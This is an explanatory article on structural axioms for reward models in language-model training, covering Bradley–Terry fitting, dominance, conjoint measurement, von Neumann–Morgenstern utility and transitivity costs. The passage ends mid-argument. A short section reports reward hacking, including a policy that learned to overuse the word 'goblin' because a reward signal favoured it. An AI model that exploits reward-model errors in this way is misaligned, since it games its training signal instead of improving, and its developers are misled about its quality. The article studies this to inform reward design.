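# Structural Axioms for Learned Reward Models: Dominance, Monotonicity and Independence

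## What is a reward model, and where can an axiom be imposed on it?

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response to a prompt with a single number, which estimates how good the response is. Developers of large language models use these scores late in training to make a model more helpful or less harmful, because nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness or harm. A structural axiom is a rule that the scores must follow whatever the training data contain. For example, if two responses differ only in that one does more harm, the more harmful one must not score higher. Utility theory, measurement theory and social choice theory (the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one) contain many such rules, mostly written with consumers, gamblers and voters in mind. Whether a rule suits a reward model depends on what people value and on which part of the system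 the rule constrains.

### How developers make and use a reward model

A reward model is trained on people's choices between two responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the annotator preferred that answer. Developers collect such comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

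To get from choices to numbers, the standard method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference of their scores. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail),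 the result is exactly the formula above. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses.

Training then looks for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising this loss over all the comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

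A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two responses score equally, 0.13 if the preferred response scores two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues write this as $r(x,y) = \eta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of internal features that the network computes from the prompt and response, and $\eta$ is a list of weights. The feature list has 4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 in GPT-3. If the features stay fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature lists, but developers usually train the whole network, features included. Either way, no feature is labeled "harm", which makes it hard to write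 a rule about harm.

Finally the developers train the policy, which is the AI model that produces the responses. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the policy from wandering too far, the objective subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage:

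$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$, then rescales the results to sum to one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a weak penalty can turn a small gap in score into a large shift of probability. With $\tau = 0.1$, a reward advantage of half a point multiplies the reference model's odds of one response against another by about 148, so a seemingly negligible error in the reward model may noticeably change the policy.

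Some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), combine the two steps by training the policy directly on the comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) shows how DPO rearranges the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. A response's reward is the penalty strength times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original probability. DPO therefore still scores responses, and one can ask which axioms those scores obey.

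### Hacking, unfamiliar inputs and wrong assumptions

Reward hacking is when a policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model instead of doing better. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a mild case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's answers used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and the habit grew in later models. OpenAI traced it to a reward signal for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The policy produced these words because they earned reward, although nobody had intended this, and the habit spread to conversations without the Nerdy setting.

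An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the reward model's training data. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reward model picked the preferred response 72.3% of the time on familiar material. When the experimenters replaced certain words in the responses with random ones, accuracy fell to 65.69%. Such inputs are hard to avoid during policy training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

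Misspecification means assuming a structure that the true preferences do not have. Take three annotators who rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each of them is perfectly consistent. Yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No numbers can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A Bradley–Terry model with a free score for each response gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, when the true figure is 67%. More data of the same kind will not repair this, because the assumption is at fault and not the sample. (Wang and colleagues use "reward misspecification" more loosely, for any reward that fails to preserve the ordering of the true objective.)

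An axiom is an additional assumption about what people value. If it is true, it can guide the score on inputs that no annotator has seen, but if it is false, the developers have deliberately imposed a constraint that makes the model misspecified.

### Three places where an axiom can apply

Several of the axioms concern attributes, which are scored properties of a response such as helpfulness, harm or one item of a rubric. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals, based on questions such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. If we write the final score as a function of such attributes, $r = g(\text{helpfulness}, \text{harm}, \dots)$, an axiom can restrict *the shape of the score*.

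Two of the axioms, monotonicity and dominance, apply here. Monotonicity in an attribute requires that the score never move in the wrong direction as that attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. Dominance requires that a response score higher than another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. A model that gives every response a zero is monotone in every attribute but violates dominance, which requires a strictly higher score. An engineer can test either axiom on a finished model without annotators by raising the harm rating, holding the other ratings fixed and checking how the score changes. The test relies on accurate ratings, so if the harm rating misses a subtle danger, the score can satisfy both axioms and still reward the danger.

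An axiom can instead concern *the preferences the score expresses*, that is, which things it ranks above which. Any single score brings two such conditions with it, as Zeng and colleagues note: the preferences are complete (the score can compare any two responses) and transitive (no cycles like the one above). The independence axioms go further. They share a name and little else:

- Preferential independence: how two levels of some attributes compare does not depend on the fixed level of the others. If more helpfulness is better in a harmless answer, it is also better in a harmful one. Anyone who has thought about helpful instructions for a burglary will see that this can fail.
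- Independence over lotteries: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is preferred. A policy is itself a gamble, since it draws its response at random. So if policy P is better than policy Q, then a coin flip between P and some policy R should be better than a coin flip between Q and R.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the comparison of two options does not depend on which other options are present. If A beats B, it still beats B after C joins the list.

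These axioms are claims about what people want, so experiments can test them. They are appealing because of representation theorems, which prove that preferences obey certain axioms exactly when a score of a particular form describes those preferences.

The last place to impose an axiom is *the rule that turns feedback into a score*. Training turns a set of comparisons into a score, and an axiom can restrict how the score depends on the comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. It argues that fitting one score to all annotators is a sensible way to average out their mistakes if mistakes are the only reason they differ. But if they differ because they hold different values, the fit amounts to an election and should be judged as a voting system would be.

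Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality, is the least demanding requirement for such a system. If every judge or principle prefers A to B, the learned score must rank A above B. Ge and colleagues note that every standard voting method satisfies this requirement in the classical setting, where voters rank all the candidates and the method can put them in any order.

Monotonicity in feedback is also a condition on the learning rule. It requires that telling the learner A is better than B never lowers A's score or raises B's. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, state it as a comparison of two datasets. If the second differs from the first only by changes in favour of A, then A's score must be at least as high after training on the second as after training on the first. Testing this requires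 changing the feedback and retraining, so examining a single trained model is not enough. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, distinguish this condition on individual scores from a weaker one on the gap between them. Suppose A and B score 3 and 2, an annotator prefers A, and retraining moves the scores to 2.5 and 1. The gap has widened in A's favour, which satisfies the weaker condition, but A's own score has dropped, so A may now lose to a response that the annotator never looked at.

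The three places overlap a little. For instance, social choice theorists also state IIA as a condition on voting rules, and dominance could be read as a claim about preferences. All three are separate from the policy, and Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a policy that has them.

### What dominance settles

Dominance sounds too obvious to argue about, and it is worth seeing how far it goes. Here are four invented responses to the same prompt, with helpfulness and harm both scored from 0 to 10:

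| Response | Helpfulness | Harm | Must score above | Left open against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | B, D | C |
| B | 6 | 1 | D | C |
| C | 9 | 4 | none | A, B, D |
| D | 5 | 3 | none | C |

Dominance settles three of the six pairs. A beats B because it is more helpful and no more harmful, and A and B both beat D because they are more helpful and less harmful. The three open pairs all involve C, which is both the most helpful response and the most harmful.

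A simple score, helpfulness minus $w$ times harm, shows how open they are. With $w = 0.25$, the four responses get 7.75, 5.75, 8 and 4.25, and C comes first. With $w = 5$, they get 3, 1, −11 and −10, and C comes last. Both scores satisfy dominance. Dominance doesn't determine when a gain on one attribute makes up for a failure on another, and the difficult cases in alignment are usually about this kind of compensation. It does rule out a score that puts D on top, perhaps because D is the longest answer.

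### Attributes as voters

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) models constitutional-style training, where annotators or AI judges compare responses against written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It treats each principle as a voter, which connects dominance, a restriction on the reward function's shape, to unanimity, a restriction on the training rule.

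Let $a_1, \dots, a_k$ be the attributes, each scored so that higher is better (harm becomes harmlessness). Let voter $i$ prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ exactly when $a_i(y) > a_i(y')$. Every voter then prefers $y$ exactly when $y$ is better on every attribute, so unanimity and dominance require $r(y) > r(y')$ in the same cases. In the table, the helpfulness voter and the harmlessness voter agree that A and B each beat D, but they disagree on every pair that includes C.

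A and B are equally harmful, so the harmlessness voter is indifferent between them. Unanimity in its usual form applies only when every voter has a strict preference, so it does not rank this pair, whereas dominance ranks A higher. A stronger version of unanimity, which requires only that at least one voter prefers A and none prefers B, also ranks A higher.

Treating principles as voters makes unanimity matter more than it would in an election among people. Hollender and Kraiczy observe that full agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. With only two or three principles, it will be common. However, the training data must contain a separate verdict for each principle. If annotators give only an overall judgement, the voters are people again, and a rule that respects their unanimous judgements guarantees nothing about harm.

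The usual definition of unanimity covers only pairs of responses that appear in the data, but a reward model mostly scores responses that nobody has compared. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the definition by assuming that each voter, here a principle, has a fixed direction in the model's feature space and prefers whichever response lies further along it. Whether all the voters agree then depends only on the direction of the difference between two responses in that space, so one can impose the unanimity requirement for every such direction, including those missing from the training set.

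## What does each axiom guarantee about a score?

Dominance and unanimity concern only which of two responses scores higher. Policy training also uses the size of the gap, and under a weak KL penalty even a small gap can change the policy noticeably, so it matters whether the gaps mean anything. Representation theorems settle this by proving how far the scores can be changed and still represent the same preferences, given that those preferences obey a set of axioms. Stronger axioms make the scores more meaningful, but real people are more likely to violate them.

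### Completeness and transitivity give a ranking

Suppose a person can compare any two responses in a finite set, with ties allowed, and their preferences never form a cycle. If each response's score is the number of responses it beats, then A scores higher than B exactly when the person prefers A to B.

If there are infinitely many possible responses, a score may not be able to represent complete and transitive preferences. For example, when harm and helpfulness vary continuously, someone might always prefer the less harmful response, however small the difference, and use helpfulness only to break ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no score represents them. Each level of harm would need its own separate interval of scores to hold the different levels of helpfulness. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, but there are more levels of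 harm than fractions. A harm rating with ten levels avoids the problem.

A ranking determines only the order of the scores. If scores of 1, 2 and 4 represent someone's preferences over responses A, B and C, then so do −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which come from replacing each score $s$ by $-1/s$. The gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B in the original scores, but half of it in the new ones. Any strictly increasing transformation is allowed, so "B beats A" is meaningful but "C beats B by more than B beats A" is not. Such a score is called ordinal. This test of meaningfulness, whether a statement stays true under every permitted transformation, goes back to the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, review the theory that grew out of it and caution that nobody had yet worked out when the test is adequate.

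### Cancellation gives a sum of attribute scores

Many developers would like a score that is a sum of separate terms, such as $r = f(\text{helpfulness}) + g(\text{harmlessness})$. Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when preferences allow such a score. The economist Gérard Debreu published a version in 1960, and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published one with weaker assumptions in 1964.

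Physicists measure length by laying rods end to end, and nobody can do that with loudness or helpfulness. As Narens and Luce recount, a majority of a British scientific commission concluded in 1940 that fundamental measurement in psychology was therefore impossible. Conjoint measurement gets round the difficulty by using one attribute as a ruler for the other:

1. Start with a response at helpfulness $a_0$ and harmlessness $p_0$, and pick a slightly safer level $p_1$.
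2. Find the helpfulness $a_1$ that exactly makes up for the missing safety, so that $(a_1, p_0)$ is as good as $(a_0, p_1)$.
3. Find the $a_2$ for which $(a_2, p_0)$ is as good as $(a_1, p_1)$, and carry on in the same way.

If the score is a sum, each step from one $a$ to the next changes the score by the same amount as the step from $p_0$ to $p_1$, so the steps are equal units of helpfulness.

For two attributes, the conditions that guarantee an additive score are completeness, transitivity, preferential independence, a cancellation condition and two technical ones. Solvability ensures that the matching levels in the procedure exist. The Archimedean condition ensures that enough small steps will eventually pass any level, so that no difference is infinitely larger than another. Narens and Luce state cancellation for ties, as the Thomsen condition. The version for preferences, double cancellation,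 is easier to test. Write $(h, s)$ for a response with helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, and $\succsim$ for "at least as good as":

$$(h_1, s_0) \succsim (h_0, s_1) \ \text{ and } \ (h_2, s_1) \succsim (h_1, s_2) \quad \Longrightarrow \quad (h_2, s_0) \succsim (h_0, s_2)$$

Any additive score obeys this. The two premises become $f(h_1) + g(s_0) \ge f(h_0) + g(s_1)$ and $f(h_2) + g(s_1) \ge f(h_1) + g(s_2)$. Adding them and cancelling $f(h_1)$ and $g(s_1)$ gives the conclusion, $f(h_2) + g(s_0) \ge f(h_0) + g(s_2)$.

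Dominance does not imply double cancellation. Here is an invented ranking of nine responses, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

| | Safety 0 | Safety 1 | Safety 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Helpfulness 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Helpfulness 2 | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so dominance holds. Preferential independence also holds, because more helpfulness is better at every level of safety and more safety is better at every level of helpfulness. But double cancellation fails. The response at (1, 0) beats the one at (0, 1), by rank 3 to rank 2, and the response at (2, 1) beats the one at (1, 2), by 8 to 7. Double cancellation then requires (2, 0) to be at least as good as (0, 2), but (2, 0) loses by 4 to 5. No choice of $f$ and $g$ can therefore reproduce this table, and stretching or squeezing the overall score won't help, because that leaves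 the ranking unchanged.

There is nothing foolish about the ranking. When both responses are reasonably safe, this person leans towards the more helpful one, but would rather have a useless harmless answer than a very helpful dangerous one. An additive score would be misspecified for someone like that. (With three or more attributes that all matter, Debreu's theorem needs no separate cancellation condition, provided preferential independence holds for every group of attributes. Whether rubrics meet that requirement is an empirical matter.)

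When an additive score exists and the technical conditions hold, it is nearly unique. The only changes allowed are multiplying $f$ and $g$ by the same positive number and adding a constant to each. Differences in score can therefore be compared, even between attributes. For example, "Going from 2 to 3 in helpfulness is worth twice as much as going from 2 to 3 in safety" is either true or false. But "This answer gets more of its score from helpfulness than from safety" has no meaning, because the choice of the two constants can change the answer.

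A coarse rubric determines the scores much less precisely. If each attribute is pass or fail and a person ranks helpful-only above safe-only, any scores that make helpfulness worth more than safety fit this ranking, whether it is worth 1.01 times as much or 100 times. There are no intermediate levels to narrow that range. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when additive scores are unique even though every attribute has only finitely many levels.

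### Gambles give an expected score

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found another route to meaningful gaps in the 1940s, by asking about gambles. Their theorem uses completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles, and two further axioms. Independence over lotteries requires that for any gambles $A$, $B$ and $C$ and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1,

$$A \succsim B \iff pA + (1-p)C \ \succsim\ pB + (1-p)C$$

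where $pA + (1-p)C$ means playing $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise. Continuity requires that if $A$ is best and $C$ worst, some mixture of the two is exactly as good as $B$. Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a score $u$ for outcomes such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, gives a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

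Suppose the best outcome is an excellent answer, with score 1, and the worst is a harmful answer, with score 0. To score a refusal, we ask a person to compare a certain refusal with a gamble that gives the excellent answer with probability $p$ and the harmful answer otherwise. If the person finds the two equally good at $p = 0.95$, the refusal scores 0.95. Independence lets us use this score in other gambles, because we can replace the refusal with the gamble that is equally good. A coin flip between a refusal and a harmful answer must therefore be as good as a 47.5% chance of the excellent answer and a harmful answer otherwise.

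The resulting score is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. If an excellent answer, a refusal and a harmful answer score 1, 0.95 and 0, they could equally score 0, −5 and −100. Ratios of gaps are meaningful because they are the same on both scales: the gap between harmful and refusal is 19 times the gap between refusal and excellent. Because the zero point is arbitrary, it is not meaningful to say that a refusal is 95% as good as an excellent answer. Such a score is cardinal, and measurement theorists call its scale an interval scale, as they do for temperature in Celsius.

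In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) show how to compare gaps in utility using only preferences. Saying that A beats B by as much as C beats D means being indifferent between two fair coin flips, one between A and D and the other between B and C, because $u(A) - u(B) = u(C) - u(D)$ rearranges to $\tfrac12 u(A) + \tfrac12 u(D) = \tfrac12 u(B) + \tfrac12 u(C)$.

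Score gaps inferred from choices between gambles need not match gaps inferred from trade-offs between attributes. Suppose three responses have additive scores of 0, 36 and 100. A person may rank sure responses by these totals but judge gambles by the average of their square roots, which are 0, 6 and 10. A coin flip between the worst and best responses then averages 50 on the totals, which beats the middle response's 36, but only 5 on the square roots, which loses to 6. The totals correctly describe how this person trades off attributes, and the square roots correctly describe which risks the person accepts. A developer who averages a score over a policy's outputs needs the kind that describes risks.

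Continuity also has a drawback. It rules out the preferences of someone who would accept no chance of a catastrophic answer, however small, in exchange for any improvement elsewhere, because for them no mixture of excellent and catastrophic answers is as good as a merely adequate one. An expected score can penalize a catastrophic answer heavily, but an improvement elsewhere will always outweigh the penalty if the catastrophe is unlikely enough.

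### Stochastic dominance

Ranking gambles by expected score satisfies a form of dominance called first-order stochastic dominance. Gamble P dominates gamble Q in this sense if, for every grade of outcome, P is at least as likely as Q to yield that grade or better, and for at least one grade it is more likely. The comparison involves no trade-offs, and all we need to know about the outcomes is how they rank.

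Every expected score that rises with the grade respects this. If grades run from 1 to $n$ and grade $k$ scores $r_k$, the average score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = r_1 + \sum_{k=2}^{n} (r_k - r_{k-1}) \Pr(\text{grade} \ge k)$$

Every score starts at $r_1$, and each further grade reached adds the next increment. All the increments are positive, and P is at least as likely as Q to reach each grade, so P has the higher average.

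The same applies to policies, since for a given prompt each policy is a gamble over responses. In this invented example, three policies produce responses of grades 1 to 4:

| Policy | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Average if grades score 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average if grades score −100, 0, 1, 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.0 | −9.26 |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 1.6 | −19.38 |
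| R | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

P reaches grade 2 or better 90% of the time, grade 3 or better 70%, and grade 4 40%, while Q does so 80%, 60% and 20% of the time. P therefore dominates Q, so it wins under both sets of scores and any other increasing set. R never gives an excellent or a terrible answer, and neither P nor Q dominates it. Whether R is the best or the worst of the three policies depends on how bad a grade 1 answer is. People doing safety work usually want to know this, but ranking the grades correctly cannot settle it.

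The requirement that the score increase with the payoff is easy to break by accident. A coin flip between \$1 and \$3 dominates a sure \$1. But if we score each payoff $x$ as $x - 0.3x^2$, a common type of formula for discouraging risk, the sure \$1 scores 0.7 and the coin flip averages only 0.5, because \$3 scores 0.3.

### From single prompts to whole policies

A policy answers many prompts, and a change that improves it on some may damage it on others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, extend the gamble theorem to this setting. They consider a developer with preferences over whole policies and prove that the preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent exactly when there is a reward $r(x,y)$ for which the developer always prefers the policy with the larger total

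$$\sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the chance that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The proof borrows from decision theory under uncertainty, with prompts in the role of states of the world. The formula has no separate term for how often a prompt occurs or how much it matters, so $r$ has to include both.

This reward is unique up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a constant for each prompt. Adding 1,000 to the score of every response to a cookery question changes no comparison between policies, because every policy must give some response to that question. The score of a medical answer therefore can't be meaningfully compared with the score of a cookery answer, but improvements in the two answers can be, and choosing between policies depends on that comparison.

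Binary comparisons do not supply that information. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which policy A corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, while policy B is better by 0.2 on each of two other prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better by 99.6 overall. They prove that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always pick the best available policy. The proof uses two policies, each better on one of two prompts, and two developers who agree on every comparison of responses but disagree about which prompt matters more. Both developers generate the same dataset, so an algorithm returns the same policy to both, and that policy is wrong for one of them.

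The comparisons in this theorem contain no errors, whereas the Bradley–Terry model uses errors to infer the gap between two scores. The more consistently annotators prefer a response, the further ahead the model puts it. If the model is true, frequencies do reveal differences in score. Whitfill and Slocum object that frequencies measure the wrong thing. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous health advice, so if the frequencies are equal, the model gives both pairs the same gap. This objection is serious because disagreement among annotators reflects how hard a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, but this matters less because a reward model pools evidence from similar pairs.

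Their remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected these amounts from five annotators on more than 25,000 pairs and trained a variant of DPO to match them. They then had annotators choose between two policies that differed on only three prompts, few enough to judge each policy as a whole. Over 401 cases, the variant favoured the annotator's preferred policy 90% of the time, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the variant was right 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%.

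Gains in full-scale training were smaller. On held-out data the two methods picked the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), but the payment-trained model did better when the test weighted each case by its amount (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on differences of style. These results fit the hope that amounts direct training towards important cases. However, the annotators only stated amounts and never paid them, and the theory holds only if each extra dollar is worth the same to a person regardless of how much they have already spent. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation to make people comparable. The theorem allows any one person's scale to be stretched freely, but it gives no reason for two people's scales to have the same spread.

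### Rewards for each step

Reinforcement learning often gives rewards during a task instead of once at the end. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards. Bowling and colleagues work out which preferences fit this hypothesis. They start from preferences over gambles whose outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions).

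The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already give every history a score, and one could define the reward for a step as the resulting change in score. That reward may depend on everything that happened before. To get a reward that depends only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every possible step $t$ there must be a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, such that putting $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ multiplies the gap between them by exactly that factor:

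$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

The axiom is an indifference between two gambles, so it does not assume that scores exist. Preferences obey all five axioms exactly when some reward $r$ satisfies $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$, with gambles ranked by their average $u$. The value of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest.

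Here the reward is unique up to a positive multiplier, so we can no longer add a constant. Adding a constant to the score of a finished response is harmless, but adding a positive constant to every step favours long histories over short ones.

The fifth axiom rules out some ordinary preferences, such as wanting consistent spelling, whether British or American. A user with this preference wants a British second paragraph after a British first paragraph, and an American one after an American one. The factor $\gamma(t)$ can shrink a preference between second paragraphs but cannot reverse it, so a reward that scores each paragraph separately cannot express the user's preference for consistency. A reward that also depends on the earlier text can express it. A reward model that takes the whole prompt and response as input already does this, and it needs the fifth axiom only if developers split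 its score into separate rewards for parts of the response.

### Does independence over lotteries hold?

Independence is the most disputed of these axioms. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that lead many people to violate it:

- \$1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- An 11% chance of \$1 million, or a 10% chance of \$5 million, with nothing otherwise.

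Many people take the certain million in the top pair and the chance of \$5 million in the bottom pair. No expected score can produce both choices. After subtracting the 89% chance that both options share, taking the certain million implies that $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5) + 0.01\,u(0)$, while taking the chance of \$5 million in the bottom pair implies the reverse inequality. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes that a large replication has confirmed patterns of this kind, and that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky addressed the conflict in developing prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk.

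One reply is that people's choices are a poor guide to their goals. Bowling and colleagues argue that how people pursue a goal differs from how they would rationally express it. This may apply to a developer who states a goal after careful thought, but it helps less with a reward model, which is trained on people's choices.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* describes another reply, from the philosopher Isaac Levi. He argued in 1986 that people may have no settled utilities or probabilities, so they cannot compare some options. On this view, the Allais choices violate completeness but not independence. A score still cannot represent such preferences, because it gives each outcome a single number, which makes every pair comparable.

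One could also describe the outcomes differently. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million brings a regret that getting nothing in a long-shot gamble does not. If those are different outcomes, the Allais choices are consistent with an expected score. But any violation can be explained this way, so the axiom would no longer rule anything out.

Annotators hardly ever compare gambles, so ordinary preference data provide no evidence for or against independence. Developers assume the axiom when they train the policy to maximise an average score.

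Some safety goals violate independence even when the people setting them aren't confused. Bowling and colleagues show this for constrained objectives, which maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose the goal is to maximise helpfulness with average harm no higher than 2. Policy A has helpfulness 5 and harm 1, and policy B has helpfulness 9 and harm 3. B exceeds the limit, so A is preferred. Now mix each of them half and half with a policy that always refuses, which has zero helpfulness and harm. The mixture with A has helpfulness 2.5 and harm 0.5. The mixture with B has helpfulness 4.5 and harm 1.5, which is within the limit, so it is now preferred. Under such a goal, a policy can offset harmful answers by refusing more often elsewhere. That will lead some people to distrust limits on averages and others to distrust independence. In either case, no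 fixed expected score reproduces the constrained goal's preferences over all policies.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms when making choices rather than serving as reward models. To test completeness, they asked each question twice with the options swapped. For transitivity, they used sets of three options, some of them moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life. For continuity, they offered \$20 against a gamble between \$30 and \$10, raised the chance of \$30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched its choice only once. Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately.

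The independence results are weaker evidence than they appear. The prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so a model could pass by calculating expected values, whatever it would choose without that instruction. The sample question offers a 67% chance of \$30 or a 67% chance of \$20, with \$10 otherwise either way. The first option stochastically dominates the second, so even a person who violates independence by making the Allais choices would pick it. A proper test of independence would use gambles where neither option dominates and give no instruction about what to maximise.

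Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation, without specifying a goal. The models answered with a single letter. When one investment had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, all twelve models favoured it every time. Having a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation is not the same as stochastic dominance, and a risk-seeking investor could reasonably choose the other investment. Transitivity held in at least 95% of the tested cases for eleven models and in 86% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. The study did not test independence over lotteries.

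The study found that the models' rankings were steadier than the strength of their preferences. In every model, adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed the odds between the original two, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The change was large in some models. Developers who use language models in place of human annotators therefore have better grounds for trusting which response a model prefers than for treating a score difference as a measure of how strongly the model prefers it.

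## Which axioms does an ordinary reward model already obey?

A reward model trained on those investment choices could not reproduce the effect of the third option, because it scores each response using only the prompt and that response. Some axioms therefore hold by construction, even if the people or models supplying the comparisons violate them. Giving each response a single score guarantees completeness and transitivity, and the Bradley–Terry formula adds IIA. Neither the score nor the formula involves attributes, so they don't guarantee dominance or monotonicity in an attribute.

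### Transitivity and the cycle constraint

No training data can make a single score intransitive, because numbers cannot form a cycle.

The Bradley–Terry model also restricts how strong the preferences can be. It equates the difference between two scores with the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first response to the second:

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B)$$

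Around any three responses, the differences cancel:

$$[r(A)-r(B)] + [r(B)-r(C)] + [r(C)-r(A)] = 0$$

If the odds are two to one for A over B and two to one for B over C, the model must predict four to one for A over C, or 80%. If only 70% of annotators prefer A to C, the model can't fit the data exactly, even though the preferences contain no cycle.

The fit is worse for a true cycle, such as the one produced by the three annotators who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each response beats the next by two to one, so the three log-odds sum to $3\log 2$, about 2.08, but the model's log-odds must sum to zero. At least one predicted log-odds must therefore be off by $\log 2$ or more. The best fit predicts 50% for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693 per comparison, while a predictor without this constraint could give each majority preference 67% and reach 0.637. Describing these preferences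 with a single score per response therefore adds 0.057 to the average loss.

### Why richer features cannot remove the cost

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how this cost depends on the features that the network computes from a response. They start from the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, $\mathcal{L}^*$, and split a reward model's excess over it into two parts:

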